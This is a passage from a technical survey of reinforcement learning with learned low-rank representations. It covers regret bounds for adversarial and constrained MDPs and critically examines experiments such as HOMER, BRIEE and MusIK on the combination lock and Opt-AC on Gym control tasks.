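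Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback*, attribute POLO's slow rate to this overlap. POLO explores too little at the start, so its policy updates use inaccurate action-values. Their method separates the two tasks. The agent first runs RAFFLE for K₀ episodes, ignoring the rewards, and then optimises its policy in the resulting model. The first phase adds at most order K₀ to the regret. The model's error is about 1/√K₀, which adds about K/√K₀ over the remaining episodes. The two terms balance at K₀ = K^(2/3), giving regret of order H³(d²+A)K^(2/3). For a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 100,000 for POLO's K^(5/6).

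With bandit feedback, the agent sees only the rewards it collects. Liu and colleagues prove that regret must then grow with the number of observations unless the rewards have structure, because the reward for one observation may give no information about the reward for another. When the rewards are linear in φ\*, Liu and colleagues again obtain K^(2/3) regret, but only with computationally inefficient algorithms. Their oracle-efficient algorithms start from a policy cover found by VoX and achieve K^(4/5) regret.

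*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) lowers the regret to order √K for linear rewards with either kind of feedback, using a general model-based method. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to model-free learning with bandit feedback. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) points out that none of these earlier results combines √K regret with polynomial computing time. Its own algorithm achieves both but requires known features.

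### Constraints and the cost of random actions

In a constrained MDP the agent also collects a utility g(x,a), such as a measure of safety, and the expected total utility V_g must be at least some threshold c. A standard approach is to maximise V_r + Y·V_g, where V_r is the expected total reward and Y ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. The agent raises Y when the estimated utility is below c and lowers it when the estimate is above c. These primal-dual methods assume that some policy exceeds the threshold by a margin θ, which keeps the necessary Y below about 1/θ.

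REP-PD-TEG, an October 2026 method by Zhou and colleagues, adds this update to a scheme like REP-UCB's and applies the bonus to both the reward and the utility. Its *soft violation* is the total shortfall in utility over K rounds, where a surplus in one round can offset a deficit in another. *Hard violation* counts only the deficits. If the threshold is 0.5 and the agent alternates between policies with utilities 0.4 and 0.6, the soft violation after 1,000 rounds is zero and the hard violation is 50.

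If the features were known, the agent would not need deliberately random actions. LSVI-UCB can always follow its current policy because its bonus is large for any untried action whose features point in a new direction. With a learned φ̂, the bonus can be small for an untried action. Suppose a robot has only chosen "stay". The fit can give "go" the same features as "stay" without lowering the likelihood, since the data contain no example of "go". The bonus for "go" is then small even though the model's prediction may be completely wrong. Random actions prevent this by putting every action into the data, but they are dangerous for a robot that can hit something.

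Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish the policies the algorithm returns from those it executes. In round k, the executed policy takes a random action with probability k^(-p) and otherwise follows the planned policy. A smaller p means more random actions and better data, which lowers the returned policies' regret and soft violation, both of order K^(1/2+p). However, executing the random actions adds about K^(1-p), which grows as p shrinks.

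| Algorithm | Regret, returned policies | Violation, returned policies | Both, with random actions charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| REP-PD-TEG | √K | √K (soft) | K^(3/4) |
| REP-PD-H-TEG | K^(3/4) | √K (hard) | K^(7/8) |
| MFRLC | K^(3/4) | K^(3/4) (soft) | no bound |

The middle columns use p = 0, so every data-collecting action is random. The last column uses p = 1/4 for REP-PD-TEG and p = 1/8 for REP-PD-H-TEG. When the total violation grows as K^(7/8), halving the average violation takes 256 times as many rounds. The summary of Zhou and colleagues' √K bounds leaves out two factors that appear in their theorem. One is the cap on the bonus, which has to be at least of order √d, and the other is a factor of 1/θ in the regret bound.

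REP-PD-H-TEG controls hard violation by testing each policy before returning it. The test subtracts the bonus and a further error term from the estimated utility, and the policy passes if the result is at least c. The algorithm raises Y until a policy passes or Y reaches K^(1/4). If Y reaches K^(1/4) first, the algorithm uses the last candidate even though it failed the test. The algorithm therefore limits the total violation but does not guarantee safety in every round.

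MFRLC, from the November 2026 paper *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, replaces the likelihood fit with BRIEE's min-max features and so does not need Υ. Its regret and soft violation are of order H³d²A^(3/2)K^(3/4)/θ. The exponent 3/4 arises here because the squared feature error falls only as 1/√k, as with BRIEE, and the bound would be no better even if random actions added no regret. The paper leaves open whether √K is possible with unknown features. Zhou and colleagues had already proved that rate for returned policies, but they assumed a class Υ.

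The bounds in both papers leave out most of what happens during data collection. MFRLC runs 2H additional episodes for each one that counts, so with H = 10 the bound excludes 20 of every 21 episodes. Even the last column of the table accounts only for the value of a policy that mixes in random actions, not for the episodes that collect the data, which are part of the risk for a physical robot.

### Choosing among features that are already correct

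*Provably Efficient Representation Learning in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses "representation learning" to mean choosing, from a set of correct representations, the one that lets the agent learn fastest. Its motivating example is a robot whose sensors differ in accuracy from place to place. The paper's algorithm, ReLEX, assumes that every φ in Φ satisfies P(x'|x,a) = φ(x,a)ᵀMψ(x') for a known ψ and some unknown matrix M that depends on φ. In the settings above, by contrast, most candidates in Φ are wrong and the learner has to find one that describes the transitions.

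For each state-action pair, ReLEX computes an optimistic action-value with each φ and uses the smallest. All are valid upper bounds, so the smallest is the closest to the true value. A single incorrect φ could make the method miss the best action, because its estimate might lie below the true value.

The regret is no worse than with the best single φ, up to a factor of log|Φ|. It can stop growing if the best action beats every other by a fixed gap and the features satisfy a coverage condition. Suppose the optimal policy always produces the features (1,0). If an inferior action has the features (0,1), the agent can only rule it out by trying it from time to time. If another correct φ assigns that action (1/2,0), the data from the optimal policy are enough to rule it out. The coverage condition requires the class to contain at least one φ of this second kind for every state-action pair.

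Zhang, He and colleagues suggest running this kind of selection after FLAMBE or MOFFLE has found the correct features. So far the guarantee requires ψ to be known. In a general linear MDP, their analysis gives a regret that grows with |Φ| itself, because taking the minimum over all candidates greatly enlarges the set of possible value functions.

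## Experiments and what they test

The HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK papers all test their algorithms on the combination lock, an environment that Misra and colleagues built to suit methods of this kind. A separate group of papers, including the one that tests Opt-AC, learns features for standard control tasks such as making a simulated robot run.

### How the lock hides its states

To produce an observation, the simulator writes the latent state as a one-hot vector with three entries and the time step as a longer one-hot vector. It joins the two, adds Gaussian noise and appends zeros until the length is a power of two, which is 128 for a lock with 100 steps. It then multiplies the result by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or -1 and whose rows are orthogonal. With four entries and no noise, for example, (1,0,0,0) becomes (1,1,1,1) and (0,1,0,0) becomes (1,-1,1,-1). No single coordinate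 identifies the state after this multiplication, but a linear map can undo it.

HOMER and BRIEE both search for a decoder among linear maps in these tests, so realizability holds almost by construction, but it may not hold for a robot's camera images.

Misra and colleagues give the noise a variance of 0.1. With that much noise, even the best policy would confuse the two good states about 1.3% of the time and would open a 100-step lock in only about a third of episodes. HOMER did better, so the experiments probably used a standard deviation of 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues list. At that value, a policy would almost never confuse the two good states, so the lock is a block MDP for practical purposes.

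### HOMER against standard deep reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), two standard methods that improve a policy network by gradient steps. They gave each method up to 10 million episodes and counted a lock as solved once a policy earned half of the optimal value. A2C and PPO solved no lock with more than three steps, and both learned to collect the decoy reward instead.

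The stronger baselines added random network distillation (RND), a common exploration bonus. RND trains one network to predict the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error can serve as a bonus for novelty. A2C and PPO with RND solved locks with up to 25 steps but failed on those with 50 and 100. HOMER solved every lock, including the one with 100 steps.

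The baselines' failure at 50 steps is a little less conclusive than it looks, because Misra and colleagues chose the weight of the RND bonus using A2C on locks with 6, 12 and 25 steps, then kept it for the longer locks and for PPO. More tuning might have helped, but it probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap to 100 steps.

HOMER's decoder also behaved as the theory predicts. At step 8 of the 100-step lock, the two good states had the same correct action, which makes them kinematically inseparable, and HOMER gave them the same code. BRIEE's decoder later behaved similarly on a 25-step lock. It could not confidently separate the good states at two steps, and at both steps those states had the same correct action.

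The code differs from the analysed algorithm in several ways. It trains separate models for the earlier and the later observation, replaces hard codes with a differentiable approximation during training, and chooses actions by predicting rewards. As a shortcut, it also extends existing policies by one action, whereas the full algorithm retrains a policy for every earlier step. This works in the lock, where the policies that reach the good states at one step are also the right starting point for the next, but it can fail in other block MDPs.

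The amount of data differs even more. HOMER's proof requires more than 10¹⁴ transitions to train the classifier at each step of this lock, but the implementation used 10,000. The experiment therefore supports the idea of exploring with learned codes, but it cannot confirm the sample bound.

### BRIEE on the original lock

Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on locks with up to 100 steps, using five random seeds. Under their stricter criterion, a lock counted as solved only when the average return over 20 test episodes was 1 after each of five consecutive policy updates.

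BRIEE solved all the locks, each in fewer episodes than HOMER. LSVI-UCB with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random linear combinations of the input, got no further than 12 steps. These features are fixed in advance, so the comparison suggests the learner has to adapt its features to the environment.

Zhang and colleagues reused Misra and colleagues' results for HOMER and for PPO with RND instead of running the methods again. Those results used a looser criterion, which favours HOMER, so the difference in criteria can't explain BRIEE's lead. But HOMER's episode count depends heavily on sample sizes that Misra and colleagues fixed in advance, and smaller ones might have been enough. The two papers' theorems also give the opposite ranking, since the bound for HOMER on this lock is many orders of magnitude lower than the bound for BRIEE.

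BRIEE's code keeps the overall loop of the algorithm but changes most of the quantities that the proof depends on:

| Component | In the theorem | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Exactly one-hot | Softmax of a linear map |
| Discriminators | Functions built from Φ and the reward | A two-layer network |
| Feature learning | Stops when the excess loss is small enough | At most 30 rounds of gradient steps |
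| Bonus coefficient | Grows as n^(1/4) | H/5 |
| Data | All past transitions | A limited buffer that drops the oldest |

For the two longest locks, the agent also starts with 10,000 episodes of random play.

The experiments had to change the bonus because the theorem's coefficient is too large to be useful. After 10,000 rounds on a lock with three latent states per step and ten actions, the coefficient is about 7,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bonus would then be at its cap of 2 for every state and action, so the planner could not use it to distinguish familiar states from new ones. This would continue until the agent had completed more than 10¹⁰ rounds. The code instead uses a coefficient of 20 for a 100-step lock.

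### Locks without blocks and locks with helpful rewards

Zhang and colleagues also changed the lock so that it is no longer a block MDP. In this version, an observation only determines a probability for each latent state, and the environment draws the state that governs the next transition from these probabilities. The transitions are still low-rank. On a lock with 30 steps, BRIEE matched the return of LSVI-UCB, which was given the true features, while PPO with RND failed completely.

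This is evidence that BRIEE does not need one-hot features in practice, although its proof requires them. But the environment departs only slightly from block structure. With Zhang and colleagues' settings and no noise, it draws the state that the observation indicates about 98.7% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about environments where observations are much more ambiguous.

Another version removes the misleading reward and gives the agent 0.1 whenever it moves to a good state, so a greedy agent can find the right actions one at a time. On a 30-step lock, BRIEE reached the optimal total of 3.9 with orders of magnitude fewer samples than PPO, and about twice as fast as it did with the misleading reward. HOMER explores without using the reward, so it could not have benefited from this change.

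Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Zhang and colleagues used a bonus coefficient here that was a tenth of the one they used on the original lock. An agent in a new environment would not know beforehand whether the reward is helpful or misleading.

### MusIK on the lock

Mhammedi and colleagues tested MusIK on the lock, using neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They compared it with HOMER and BRIEE, which they describe as the provably efficient algorithms with the best known empirical performance, but not with model-based methods. They took the results for HOMER and BRIEE from Zhang and colleagues, so the HOMER figures in all three papers come from the same original runs.

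The implementation also builds each new policy from policies for earlier steps, as HOMER's does. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that this is not valid for block MDPs in general. The experiment therefore tests a simplified version of MusIK in an environment that does not need the full backward pass. The lock also satisfies the reachability assumption, so the experiment does not test the theorem's main advance, which is to remove that assumption.

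### Features for standard control tasks

Research on *spectral representations* starts from the low-rank factorisation but aims to find training objectives that work with ordinary neural networks. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three such objectives.

Speder uses a spectral contrastive loss. Let p(x') be the overall frequency of next states, and suppose the learner wants ⟨φ,μ⟩ to approximate the ratio P(x'|x,a)/p(x'). If one expands the average squared error and drops a constant, what remains is

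E_shuffled[⟨φ(x,a), μ(x')⟩²] - 2·E_real[⟨φ(x,a), μ(x')⟩].

The first average is over pairs (x,a) combined with next states drawn separately from p, and the second is over recorded transitions. The learner can estimate both from data without computing a normalising sum. With unlimited data and flexible enough functions, the solution is the best rank-d approximation of the ratio, which is built from the ratio's leading singular vectors, hence the name "spectral".

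LV-Rep uses latent variables. It fits p(z|x,a) and o(x'|z) by variational learning, which maximises a lower bound on the likelihood:

log P(x'|x,a) ≥ E_q[log o(x'|z)] - KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x,a)).

Here q is a learned estimate of the distribution over which z produced the transition, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound is exact only if q is the true posterior distribution of z. Otherwise the fitted model may not have the highest likelihood, so the guarantee for maximum likelihood does not apply directly.

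CTRL-SR, the third method, is an improved version of the noise-contrastive approach of Zhang, Ren and colleagues.

The 2025 paper measures the average return of these methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and tasks. The agent observes quantities such as joint positions in 27 tasks and camera images in others. The experiments test whether spectral features help policy optimisation and which way of learning them works best, in a setup meant to separate the effect of the features from that of tuning. A good average return would suggest that φ is useful, but it would not show that an agent can find rare states, as it must in the lock.

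*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) lists later uses of these features in control, imitation learning and off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from another policy's data. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of research.

### Smooth transitions are approximately low-rank

Random Fourier features provide an approximate factorisation for smooth transitions such as a robot's. Suppose the state is a single number and the next state is x' = f(x,a) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Up to a constant factor, the density of x' is e^(-u²/2) with u = x' - f(x,a). This function is an average of cosines,

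e^(-u²/2) = E_ω[cos(ωu)],

where the frequency ω has a standard normal distribution. Each cosine splits into products of a function of (x,a) and a function of x':

cos(ω(x' - f)) = cos(ωf)·cos(ωx') + sin(ωf)·sin(ωx').

Averaging over d randomly drawn frequencies therefore gives a model of rank at most 2d. Because μ consists of fixed cosines and sines, the learner has to fit only f, which it can do by least squares. Huang and colleagues credit Ren and colleagues' 2022 paper *A Free Lunch from the Noise* with using this construction earlier.

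With 100 frequencies, the approximation has a typical error of 0.07, but e^(-u²/2) is only about 0.011 three standard deviations from the mean, so the model can assign negative probabilities.

Huang and colleagues extend the idea to other smooth distributions. Their algorithm, cRFF (conditional random Fourier features), draws d frequencies uniformly from a ball of radius W. It then draws N next states for the given (x,a) and averages the corresponding cosines and sines to obtain φ(x,a). The theorem assumes a D-dimensional state in a bounded region and a transition density with an upper limit. The density must also have m > D continuous derivatives, and these must vanish at the region's boundary up to order m-1. With high probability, the error in the density is then at most of order

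W^(D-m) + W^D·(1/√d + 1/√N).

The first term comes from ignoring high frequencies and shrinks as W grows. The second comes from random sampling and grows with W.

Huang and colleagues' bound requires more features for an error of ζ than the figure of about 1/ζ² that they give. Keeping the first term below ζ requires W to be about ζ^(-1/(m-D)), and the second term then requires the number of features, d, to be about ζ^(-2m/(m-D)). For a ten-dimensional state (D = 10) with m = 20, the exponent is 4 instead of 2, so an error of 0.1 requires about 10,000 features instead of 100. With m = 12, it requires about 10¹². The stated rate is accurate only for densities that are very smooth compared with the dimension.

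The guarantees also do not carry over to an approximate factorisation. The known bound for LSVI-UCB under model error includes extra regret of order ζdH per step. Even with only d = 1/ζ² features, this becomes H/ζ, which is more than the agent could lose in a whole episode and grows as the approximation improves.

### Opt-AC on six control tasks

Huang and colleagues tested a practical variant of Opt-AC on six tasks from Gym, a widely used collection of environments. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions that also rewards the policy for staying random. The variant without an exploration bonus is called cRFFSAC. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return over four seeds. Higher is better, even when the returns are negative.

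| Task | SAC | cRFFSAC | cRFFSAC with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2081 ± 465 | 2701 ± 663 | 1910 ± 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 4994 ± 99 | 6152 ± 657 | 6454 ± 479 |
| Hopper | 1316 ± 740 | 1449 ± 598 | 1431 ± 538 |
| Reacher | -4.81 ± 0.19 | -5.75 ± 0.85 | -3.86 ± 0.18 |
| Pendulum | 156 ± 3 | 153 ± 4 | 153 ± 3 |
| InvertedPendulum | -0.0028 ± 0.0 | -0.0028 ± 0.0 | -0.0029 ± 0.0 |

The learned features clearly helped on HalfCheetah. On Ant they also raised the average, but only by about one and a half standard errors over SAC, which could easily happen by chance with four seeds.

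The bonus clearly helped only on Reacher, where the result with it was the best of the three and the result without it was the worst. Its effect was within the noise on HalfCheetah and almost zero on Hopper, Pendulum and InvertedPendulum. On Ant, the average with the bonus was lower than both the average without it and SAC's average. The paper's text lists Ant as a task where the bonus consistently improves performance, but its table contradicts this.

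Very little of the analysed algorithm remains in the code:

- The theorem's learner fits pairs of consecutive transitions by maximum likelihood. The code trains a network to predict the next state by least squares and uses its last hidden layer as φ.
- SAC's gradual updates replace the backward pass that the theorem covers.
- The critic is an ordinary two-layer network on top of φ, so the experiments do not use fixed random cosines either.
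- The actions are continuous, whereas the theorem covers only finitely many.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the change to the policy updates and say that testing the revised algorithm would require new experiments. The existing experiments therefore test the general idea of combining a critic with features that predict the next state.

These tasks are also a weak test of exploration. In Ant and HalfCheetah the agent earns reward at every step for moving forwards, so it can improve gradually from the start, as in the lock with helpful rewards. The table also omits LV-Rep, Speder and CTRL, although the code builds on lvrep-rl, an open-source library for representation learning. It therefore does not show whether Opt-AC's features are better than those already available.
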